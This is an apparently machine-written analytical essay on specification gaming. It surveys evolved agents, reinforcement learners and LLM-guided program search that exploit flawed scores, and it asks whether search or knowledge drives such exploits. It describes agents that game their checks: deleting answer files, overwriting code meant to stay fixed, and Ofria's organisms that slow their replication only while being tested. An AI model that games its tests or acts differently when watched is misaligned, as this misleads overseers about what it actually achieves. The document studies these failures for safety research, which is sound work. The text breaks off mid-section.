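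In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over. Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures' scores improved nearly tenfold. These creatures had grown a long pole with a heavy head, and they kicked its bottom end into the air as they toppled.

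GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced exploits that would seem cunning if a person had devised them. Researchers gave it a sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and the other candidates received perfect scores.

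In Charles Ofria's experiment, evolution found an exploit that a planner could have found only by understanding what the experimenter was doing. Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so his system tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a time and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered them. When Ofria made the inputs random, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that speed up replication, so some passed the test by chance. The organisms had no concept of a test. They evolved these behaviors because the system removed mutants that replicated quickly during the test and kept those that replicated quickly only outside it.

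Evolution finds an exploit faster when exploits are more common among the candidates. Robert Feldt expected a long search when he evolved a controller to brake aircraft on a carrier deck, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied such large forces that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome. If so, exploits may be more common among the candidates than honest solutions, and a blind search will usually reach an exploit first.

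Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two electrical signals apart. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only on that particular chip and at the temperature of his laboratory. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, performance fell, apparently because the design used electromagnetic coupling between components. The circuit is a borderline exploit, since it did its job in the laboratory. But it shows that a search that runs trials on a real object can use physical effects that neither the designer nor the search has modelled.

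### How many attempts it took

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) give enough detail to estimate how much search one well-known exploit took. They applied a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s to eight Atari games. It starts with a neural network that has 1.7 million random weights and turns screen pixels into joystick movements. At each iteration the algorithm makes 798 randomly altered copies, has each play one game, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

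In one run of the game Q\*bert, the agent found a bug. It finished the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 and say that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug.

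Each run used 400 processors for ten hours and completed at most thousands of iterations, so it played roughly a million games. At an assumed 5 cents per processor-hour, a run would cost $200, or about 0.02 cents a game, which is close to the lower price in the invented example above.

More search helped. After at most a fifth of the ten hours, no run averaged more than about 8,300 points. Even with the full ten hours, only one run in three found the bug, and three runs of a rival evolutionary algorithm with the same computing time all averaged below 13,000. The successful network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 replays with different starting conditions, as one would expect if it had learned a series of movements but not why they worked. Blind search also failed to find some ordinary skills. In Seaquest, the evolved agent steered its submarine to the bottom and fired left and right until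 it ran out of oxygen.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, recorded a much longer search. They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point when none of them was visible and lost one otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. Neither team got any reward for touching the objects. New strategies appeared after roughly these numbers of games:

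| Strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps away at the edge of the area | 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | 380 million |

The last of these exploits a flaw in the simulator that lets agents push themselves even when they aren't touching the ground. A seeker climbs a locked ramp onto a box, grabs the box and pushes, and both slide to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the game to stop developing once the hiders locked the ramps away.

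The simulator made this search practical. Baker and colleagues report that their standard set-up took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps away, a rate of more than 1,000 games a second. At a minute each in a real room, 380 million games would take over 700 years.

But earlier learning guided the search through those 380 million episodes. By the time the seekers began riding boxes, they could already move boxes and climb ramps, and the hiders had removed their easier way in. The training also used a second network to predict future reward. The agents needed no theory of the simulator's physics, but they had considerable skill, and untrained agents moving at random would have been very unlikely to complete the whole sequence.

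### The catalogue

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public list of cases like these. A copy of the list from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. A rough sorting by method, based on the descriptions, gives:

| How the behaviour arose | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 25 | Falling creatures, the Q\*bert bug |
| Reinforcement learning | 27 | Coast Runners, the flipped Lego block, hide-and-seek |
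| Planning or training with a learned model of the environment | 3 | A planner that exploits the worst-modelled parts of its environment |
| Other methods | 7 | A program that pauses Tetris forever to avoid losing |

At least 52 of the 62 therefore come from methods that generate behaviours, score them and favour the ones that score well. This classification is approximate, partly because some systems combine several methods.

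The list doesn't include the resources each trial took, but the setting is a rough guide. More than 50 entries took place in games, simulators or other software, where a trial usually takes very few resources. Only four definitely involved physical machines: a Lego robot that reversed back and forth along a straight piece of track, a Roomba vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back, Thompson's chip, and a circuit that was supposed to generate an oscillating signal but instead picked up signals from nearby computers. A few descriptions mention a robot without making clear whether it was real.

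The record seems to fit the search view's predictions. The recorded exploits come mostly from agents that could easily make many attempts, and most of the agents knew almost nothing about the world outside their task.

### Search with a language model inside

Newer evolutionary systems use changes proposed by a language model instead of random ones. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, code called the verifier or evaluator scores the results, and the best are used in the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems.

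Their comparison with FunSearch, an earlier system of the same type, suggests how much a better model can reduce the search needed. FunSearch used millions of samples from small language models and gained nothing from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and benefits from stronger models. That is about the thousandfold reduction in the invented example, but AlphaEvolve also gives its model more context, rewrites whole files and allows longer evaluations, so the model's knowledge can't explain all of the reduction.

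A second comparison uses the same system with different models. Georgiev and colleagues ran one fairly simple problem 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with a model that cost about 15 times as much per unit of input and 30 times as much per unit of output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it was perhaps 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. More attempts therefore made up for less knowledge only on the simple problem. These results concern honest solutions, but the search treats an exploit like any other high-scoring program, so I expect exploits to follow a similar pattern.

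Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical to the quality of what AlphaEvolve finds. For instance, a verifier that checks an inequality at 1,000 points will accept a function that violates the inequality only between those points, and a search for high scores will tend to move towards such functions.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One user described a program that had created a new type of list and redefined its "length". The developers had collected common exploits in a prompt for a second AI, which criticised each experiment before it started. This caught many loopholes, but exploits still commonly emerged during the search.

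*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports unintended reward hacking in a different application, where AlphaEvolve searched for better designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved designs also improved less on test data than their progress during the search suggested. The optimiser's curse predicts such a shortfall when a search keeps the best of many imperfect measurements, even without an exploit.

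*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two exploits produced by OpenEvolve, an open-source system that works like AlphaEvolve. The task was to evolve rules for deciding which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is short. The evaluator never checked that a program kept only as many items as its budget allowed, and evolution found a change that exploited this. The researchers added the check, but in a later run, iteration 1,264 produced another exploit of the same type, this time by changing code that was supposed to stay fixed. The default instructions to the language model didn't say that any code was off limits.

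The exploit took about a thousand iterations to appear, compared with 380 million games in hide-and-seek. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but knowledge must account for part of the gap. Random changes to the characters of a program would almost never produce a working new type of list with its own definition of length. A language model can write one in a single step because it has learned how programmers define such types. The newer cases therefore support the claim that search finds exploits, but not the stronger claim that knowledge contributes little.

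### Why the catalogue proves less than it seems to

Krakovna's list shows what share of known exploits come from cheap trials. The dispute is about whether an agent is more likely to find an exploit when trials are cheap, and the list can't settle that because it has no figures for runs without exploits. Suppose researchers carry out 9,300 training runs in software and 700 on physical machines, and 1% of the runs in each group lead to a reported exploit. The resulting list would have 93 software cases and 7 physical ones, much like Krakovna's, even though trial cost made no difference to the rate of exploits. Researchers run most of their agents in software because it is cheap, and that alone could produce the pattern.

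Simulators also contain exploits that reality doesn't. Sims's creatures could get free energy by clapping their limbs together at the right angle, because of an error in how the simulator handled collisions. The shortcuts that speed up trials are often what make the physics faulty. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using larger time steps for simpler bodies. The robots evolved to have very few cells, which made the time steps so large that the robots sank into the floor between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them along.

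Exploits in software are also easier to notice. When a score jumps tenfold, somebody watches the replay and sees a pole falling over. If a medical system improved its results by favouring patients who would have recovered anyway, its score might rise only gradually, and the exploit could go unnoticed for years.

The people who compiled these records weren't trying to estimate rates. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Krakovna's list also invites submissions. Collecting cases this way favours surprising and amusing ones, but it probably misses far more exploits than it includes. Lehman and colleagues say researchers usually fix the bug and carry on without publishing the exploit.

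The list is also weak evidence about the role of knowledge, because few of the agents on it had any. An exploit that required a rich understanding of the world could not have appeared among simulated creatures that had none. People do understand the world, and they often exploit measures without much trial and error. LessWrong's entry mentions accountants who rearrange a bank's balance sheet to meet a capital requirement. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. Neither needs a million attempts, because both understand how the measure works. Coding agents that game their tests may now also rely on this kind of understanding.

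Comparisons within one experiment are more convincing than the catalogue. In the Q\*bert study, the game, its bugs and the people watching stayed the same, and the exploit appeared only in the longer runs. The hide-and-seek agents took hundreds of millions of games to start riding boxes, although the flaw was there from the beginning. Both results suggest that the amount of search matters. Researchers have since varied the amount of search deliberately, for instance in experiments on over-optimising learned reward models.

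The physical cases, Thompson's chip and the Roomba, show that exploits don't depend on simulator bugs. But little was lost on each trial there, too. The record includes few agents that had plenty of opportunity to exploit a proxy, knew little, and lost a lot with each attempt. If such agents rarely find exploits, that would support the view that ignorance restrains them, and it would also fit the trial arithmetic.

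### What a fair comparison would need

An experiment could separate search from knowledge by varying them independently in one environment. Every agent would have the same actions available, so differences in reach couldn't explain the results. Some agents would receive accurate information about how the environment and its scoring work, and others wouldn't. Within each group, the number of trials would vary, such as 100, 10,000 and a million. The researchers would have to report every run, including those without exploits, and the number of trials before the first exploit.

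They would also need a measure of the true objective that doesn't depend on the proxy, applied to ordinary-looking candidates as well as suspiciously good ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a system, Vesper, that could partly meet this need. After a candidate passes its evaluation, a separate AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper uses the result to keep exploits from becoming parents, but researchers could use the same check to count them. Researchers could also plant several exploits of known difficulty to see which ones the agents miss.

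*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) includes two methods that come close to separating search from knowledge. In one, a language model evolves a population of strategies by combining and altering the more successful ones, and the environment scores every result. In the other, the model reads a description of the same environment and looks for a loophole without any trials. The second method tests what the model can work out from its knowledge. The first doesn't test search alone, because the same model uses its knowledge to propose the changes. A third group with random changes, or with a much weaker model, would be needed to show what trials can do without that knowledge.

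Expensive trials are the hardest part to study. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit in each run, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Nobody can afford that when each run has hundreds of trials at $100 each. A practical substitute is to run cheap trials but limit their number, as a high price would. This leaves out the damage that real trials do and the people who might step in to stop them.

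The most informative result would be which exploits ignorant agents find when given extra trials. If search can substitute for knowledge, they should find the same exploits as informed agents with enough trials, and ignorance only delays them. If some exploits remain out of reach even after a million trials, as with the 60 switches, ignorance protects against those exploits for as long as it lasts.

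## The case that wrong beliefs misdirect an agent instead of restraining it

A blind searcher soon gives up on a useless dye. A planner instead compares its options in its world model and carries out only the one that scores best, so it may poison a patient before it discovers that it was wrong about the dye. On this view, planning makes matters worse, because choosing the plan with the highest predicted score often means choosing one that the world model overrates. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that the errors are now in the agent's beliefs about what its actions will cause.

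### Plans that only look good

The effect can be strong. In an invented example, surgery with a scalpel scores 80 points, and the system knows this from long experience. It also considers 100 untested dyes, all poisonous and with a true score of 0. Its predictions for the dyes are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 40 points. Any one dye has only a 2.3% chance of looking better than surgery, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 90%. In that case, the system picks a dye, expects an excellent result, and poisons the patient without removing any cancer cells.

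If the system considered only 10 dyes, the chance of this would fall to about 21%. If it considered all 100 but its errors were half as large, the chance would be about 0.3%. Wider search and larger errors therefore make each other more harmful here, whereas a system that runs real trials can make up for its ignorance by searching more.

A system with no specific beliefs about dyes would give them all the same low prediction and choose surgery instead. The danger comes from specific false beliefs, which an agent with a poor world model may or may not have.

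An attempt to exploit a proxy can also fail and still do harm. Suppose the system decides to dissolve the patient but overestimates the strength of its acid. The patient suffers terrible burns, and the cell count doesn't change. The system's mistake prevented the exploit but not the injury, and a list of successful exploits would omit this case.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a real accident in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. The accident shows that acting on false beliefs can do serious harm. It is weaker evidence for the optimiser's curse, because the car may have lacked the belief that someone was there without any search favouring that error.

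### Training inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside its own world model. They used a scenario from VizDoom, a version of the computer game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The researchers wanted the player to survive, so the proxy was sound and any failure had to have another cause.

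They first recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a neural network to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player was about to die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the network's imitation of the game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the network's internal state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to seeing a game engine's memory instead of just the screen.

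They could make the imagined game more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one on 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

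At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived almost to the limit in its world model but did no better than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model's flaws less dependable, so the agent gained less from exploiting them and more from dodging. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less from it.

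But some of the low scores don't come from exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the controller had nothing to learn. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that search leads an agent to its model's errors.

The misled agents also did about as badly as an untrained agent. Their false beliefs removed the benefit of training but did little further damage, which resembles the "useless but benign" behaviour that Marklund and colleagues expect from uninformed policies. The comparison with random play would look different in a hospital, where a patient who receives a poisonous dye is much worse off than one who receives nothing.

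### Robots that practise on generated video

The same problem now arises in robotics. Researchers want to use reinforcement learning to improve controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, but trial and error on real robots is slow and can damage them. Some therefore train the controllers on video generated by a world model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the world model shows a successful grasp, but the real robot fails when it makes the same movements. Training on such video rewards movements that work only in the video.

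They give two reasons why the errors grow. The world model bases each new stretch of video on earlier stretches it generated itself, so small errors accumulate. The controller's behaviour also changes as it learns, moving away from the behaviour in the world model's training data. The second reason matters more for the dispute, because it means optimisation leads an agent towards situations where its beliefs are less reliable, even if they were accurate to begin with.

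Even so, a flawed world model can be more useful than none. Jiang and colleagues compared several methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and allowed each method the same number of attempts in the benchmark itself:

| Method | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark | 44.6% | 14.6% |
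| WMPO, which uses a world model as an ordinary simulator | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WoVR uses a better video model and adds two precautions. It starts many imagined attempts close to a decisive moment, such as a point where the controller tends to fail, so errors have less time to build up. It also updates the world model partway through, using new attempts by the improved controller. WMPO takes neither precaution and gained nothing on long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up.

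Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report a greater success in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from recordings and from practice inside its world model, without ever acting in the real game. Hafner and colleagues emphasise the world model's accuracy, but they also penalised the agent for behaving differently from a copy of itself that imitated the recorded play, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy alone would have been enough.

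### How far ahead a flawed model can plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation much as Skalse and colleagues define hackability, with world models in place of rewards. Let *J*_true(π) be the value of a policy π in the real environment and *J*_model(π) its value according to the world model. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

*J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′) and *J*_model(π) < *J*_model(π′)

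An inaccurate world model can misdirect an agent by ranking two policies in the wrong order. If the agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions continuously, this error is almost unavoidable. The only exceptions are world models that rank all policies correctly, and cases where every policy has the same value in the model or in reality.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the real value and lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. To avoid such pairs, the two values would have to rise and fall together everywhere, and the paper proves that they would then rank all policies identically. The result still holds if the agent considers only near-optimal policies, so restricting it to competent behaviour doesn't rule out reversed pairs.

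This theorem applies equally to a world model with one tiny error and to one that is wrong about nearly everything, so it supports fewer conclusions about ignorance than it might appear to. The reversed policies may also have almost the same value, and the paper accepts that small, rare reversals probably don't matter much for safety in practice. It therefore adds a tolerance, *e*, and counts a reversal only if both differences in value are larger than *e*.

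With a tolerance, accuracy starts to matter. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which gives it an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. A γ of 0.99, for example, gives 100 steps. The model error, *d*, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to what happens next, over all situations and actions. No reversal larger than *e* is possible if the effective horizon is at most

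*H* = ((1 + *e*) + √((1 − *e*)² + 4*e*/*d*)) / 2

The paper calls *H* the safe horizon. For three tolerances, it comes to roughly these numbers of steps:

| Model error *d* | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |

When the tolerance *e* is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√*d*, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model with a hundredth of the error. A tolerance of 1 equals the most the agent can earn in one step, which is about a quarter of what it could earn over 4.2 steps but only 1% of what it could earn over 101 steps.

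The derivation uses an earlier result that limits how far a policy's predicted value can be from its real value. At an effective horizon of *h*, the two differ by at most

*B* = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)*d*)

A reversal larger than *e* is possible only if the errors in the values of two policies add up to more than 2*e*. These errors add up to at most 2*B*, so such a reversal is impossible when *B* is no larger than *e*. Solving *B* = *e* for *h* gives the safe horizon.

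A medical version of the paper's worst case shows how a small error can become serious as the horizon grows. Suppose a system earns one point for each day that a patient is alive and can prescribe either of two drugs. One is safe, the other has a 1% chance of killing the patient each day, and the system has mixed them up. At an effective horizon of 11 days, the mistake lowers the system's expected score from 11 points to 10. At 100 days, it lowers the score from 100 points to about 50.

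The guarantee is very weak for an ill-informed agent. The model error *d* depends on the single worst mistake anywhere in the model, and a poor model is likely to be badly wrong about something. As *d* approaches 1, *H* falls to 1 + *e*, or two steps when *e* is 1. A longer horizon removes the guarantee, but the agent won't necessarily choose a harmful policy, since its worst mistake may concern a situation it never encounters.

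*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that whenever an agent ranks two policies wrongly because of its world model, some mistaken reward would make a fully informed agent rank them wrongly too. Someone who sees only that the system chose the dangerous drug therefore can't tell whether it confused the two drugs or had the wrong goal.

### Shorter plans and a penalty for the unfamiliar

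An agent that knows its world model is poor can plan fewer steps ahead. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues showed in 2015 that planners should use a shorter effective horizon when data is scarce, which agrees with the formula for *H*. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a simulated balancing task, the rewards it predicted were close to the ones it received, probably because of the short horizon and the replanning.

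Short planning horizons also have drawbacks. A medical system that plans only three days ahead won't choose a treatment that takes three months to work, and it will ignore any harm that takes three months to appear, even if its world model predicts that harm correctly. A shorter horizon can therefore reduce model exploitation while making the agent more willing to exploit its proxy.

A planner can also mark down options unlike anything in its experience. In the dye example, taking 80 points off every untested option would reduce the chance of choosing a dye from 90% to about 0.3%, as much as halving the errors would.

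Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested such a penalty on best-of-N selection. In this method a language model writes N answers to a question, and a second model, the reward model, scores them and selects the highest. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts less well when an answer is unusual, so they subtract its error from the score:

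cautious score = reward model's score − *k* × prediction error

Here *k* sets the strength of the penalty. They tried selecting by the reward model's score, by the penalty alone and by both together, with up to 512 answers per question. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the best accuracy at any number of answers and the second is the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
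|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The reward model is a learned proxy, not a world model, but it has the same weakness. Its estimates are reliable only for answers like those in its training data. On BigBench-Hard, it was so misleading that ignoring it and picking the most ordinary answer worked best. The penalty, which Yu and colleagues had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, also held up reasonably well on tasks it wasn't built for.

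Recognising an unfamiliar option takes some knowledge too. When the small network learned to predict the activity of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 answers was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method at the same penalty strength. The penalty worked well only when it drew on features that the reward model had learned. An agent that knows very little may therefore also be bad at noticing when an option is unfamiliar. An agent that is confidently wrong about a familiar drug will get no warning, because only unfamiliar options trigger one.

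Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that penalties of this sort limit how far an agent can generalise. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, found signs of this when they reduced a robot controller's reward according to how unreliable the generated video seemed. A mild reduction worked best on two of three sets of tasks, and they suggest that a severe one discards useful practice. The third set, where the video was least reliable, needed a severe reduction. On a real robot, the method raised successes from 27 to 32 out of 40, which is encouraging, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

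Bhamidipaty and colleagues prefer to correct the world model. Their method collects judgements about which of two imagined sequences is more realistic, concentrating on situations where the model is least certain. After 1,600 judgements, the share of correct predictions in a set of small mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. The judgements have to be about realism, because someone asked which sequence solves the maze better may well choose one that goes through a wall. These figures measure only the model's predictions, and an agent that plans with the corrected model could still find the remaining errors.

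### When more knowledge reduces exploitation

A large penalty for unfamiliarity would rule out the laser as well as the acid. Armstrong argues that an agent that knows its proxy is imperfect can use further knowledge to tell them apart.

An agent can know that its proxy may be wrong and still maximise it. Armstrong writes the true objective as the proxy plus an unknown gap. If the agent considers every possible gap exactly as likely as its opposite, the gaps cancel when it averages over them, and it maximises the proxy just as before. To act differently, it needs to know in which direction the proxy tends to err, and it can't learn that from the proxy.

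Follow-up records can supply some of this information. Besides living longer, patients whose operations scored well may complain more about pain, pay more taxes, thank the surgeon and have a higher risk of dementia. A system can look for treatments that improve the score while keeping these features about as common as they are after successful operations. Laser surgery passes this test, but dissolving the patient in acid does not, because the patient would not live for years or pay taxes afterwards.

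The records don't show which of these features people want. A system that tried to preserve them all might cause unnecessary pain, avoid reducing the risk of dementia and pester patients to thank it. If it gave the features too much weight, it would use the scalpel again. Armstrong suggests that people tell the system which features it is free to change, and that it start with small changes and ask for feedback. The list of features could also become a proxy, since a system with access to the hospital's files could keep the records normal without keeping the patients well.

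A more basic objection is that understanding what people meant doesn't give an agent a reason to do it. A student who copies homework usually knows what the teacher wanted. A system whose only goal is a low cell count could study the follow-up records, conclude that surgeons want their patients to live, and still choose the acid.

The objection is correct about that system, but Armstrong has a different one in mind, which treats the score as evidence about its goal. Its designers have to build it that way, and no amount of medical knowledge will turn the first system into the second. Ignorance also affects the two systems differently. Not knowing about acid may save the patient if the system only aims for a low count, but a system that treats the score as evidence may be unable to work out why acid is worse than a laser if it lacks follow-up records.

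In best-of-N selection, the reward model's internal activity already carried information that could help identify unusual answers, but selecting by the model's score alone still chose many bad ones. Accuracy improved when Yu and colleagues added that information to the selection rule.

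## Experiments that vary what an agent can do, see and learn

Finding out which limit holds a weak agent back takes experiments that change one limit and leave the others alone, because strong agents usually have more reach, better beliefs and more search power all at once. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies across the four and trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

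As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly at a size where the agent switched to a visibly different strategy.

### What the larger networks did

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that need to join a motorway. The true objective is a short average journey time and gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaces journey time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the cars already on the motorway a little. Large networks learned to stop their own cars before the junction so the motorway traffic didn't have to slow down.

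An example with invented figures shows why this scores well. Suppose ten cars are driving along a 3-kilometre stretch and one car wants to join them. If it merges, all eleven drive at 25 metres a second and each journey takes 120 seconds. If it stops, the other ten drive at 30 metres a second, and the average speed across all eleven rises to 27.3. But once the stopped car has waited for half an hour, the average journey time has reached about 255 seconds. The stopped car lowers the average speed only slightly, however long it waits, but the average journey time keeps rising for as long as the car waits.

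All of the networks could brake, so limited reach doesn't explain why the small ones behaved better. Either they didn't find the strategy during training or they couldn't learn to use it well, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Some of the other falls in true reward look less like failures. In the COVID-19 task, the larger network tightened social-distancing rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. True reward fell because it also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see signs of an outbreak. In the diabetes task, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but true reward fell because it measured the patient's expected bill. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the treatment raises the bill if preventing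 one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units, though many patients would gladly pay the difference.

Greater capability sometimes raised both the proxy and the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a pilot for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks steered better, shot less and survived longer, and they collected points by passing checkpoints, so their true reward rose too. Although this proxy worked well on average, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

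### Reach, observation and training time

Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in a single environment and with the size of the network fixed or set aside:

| What changed | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | Roughly level | Fell |
| More random testing for infection | COVID-19 | Roughly level | Fell slightly |
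| Longer training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |

Finer control modestly increases an agent's reach. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step and then made the step smaller, which mainly gave the agent more precision. True reward fell, as expected if limited reach restrains an agent. But the proxy reward barely changed, so the agents may have drifted to policies that happened to be worse for people and no better for the proxy, which isn't quite exploitation.

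More testing gave the agent better information about how many people were infected, which had a small effect. This is the closest the study comes to varying beliefs, but it is a narrow test because an agent can know the number of infections without knowing how a lockdown will change it. None of the agents received false information, so the experiment does not test whether wrong beliefs misdirect an agent.

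Longer training, which increases search, produced the clearest reversal. The true reward in this version of Riverraid was for staying alive while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. Enlarging the network had not lowered the true reward with this proxy. More search and a bigger network are therefore not interchangeable, although Pan and colleagues treat both as forms of "optimization power".

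Network size is the hardest of the four variables to interpret. A larger network can represent more policies, extract more information from its observations and learn more from each training step, so its effect combines changes in what the agent can do, see and learn. It is also the only variable the study tested on all nine proxies. The apparent ranking of the other three, with observation mattering least, could easily result from differences between the traffic, epidemic and Atari environments.

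Later researchers have reused these environments mainly to test remedies, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which introduced the definition of reward hacking relative to a reference policy, reports that keeping an agent's actions close to the reference policy's was not enough in the diabetes task. An agent could choose similar doses and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Keeping the situations an agent brings about close to those under the reference policy worked better than constraining its actions. Because small actions add up, a designer who judges an agent's reach by how modest each action looks may underestimate it.

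### One extra action

A cleaner test of reach adds one action and changes nothing else. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran this test on agents that had to find a key and open a door in a small grid world. Such tasks give a reward only at the end, so untrained agents have little to learn from, and designers often add an internal reward for behaviour that looks useful along the way. Metoyer designed this internal reward with an automatic search.

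Each candidate reward has four "needs", for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and operating a door or box. Every need *h* starts at 0.5, and events relieve it. The agent is paid by the fall in

*V* = *w*₁*h*₁² + *w*₂*h*₂² + *w*₃*h*₃² + *w*₄*h*₄²

where the search chooses the weights *w*, along with how far each event relieves a need and how fast the need grows back. After 1,440 training runs on 240 candidates and a further 120 to recheck the best ones, Metoyer froze one reward. Its weights are all positive and add up to about 2.56, so *V* starts at 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, and no episode can pay more than that in total.

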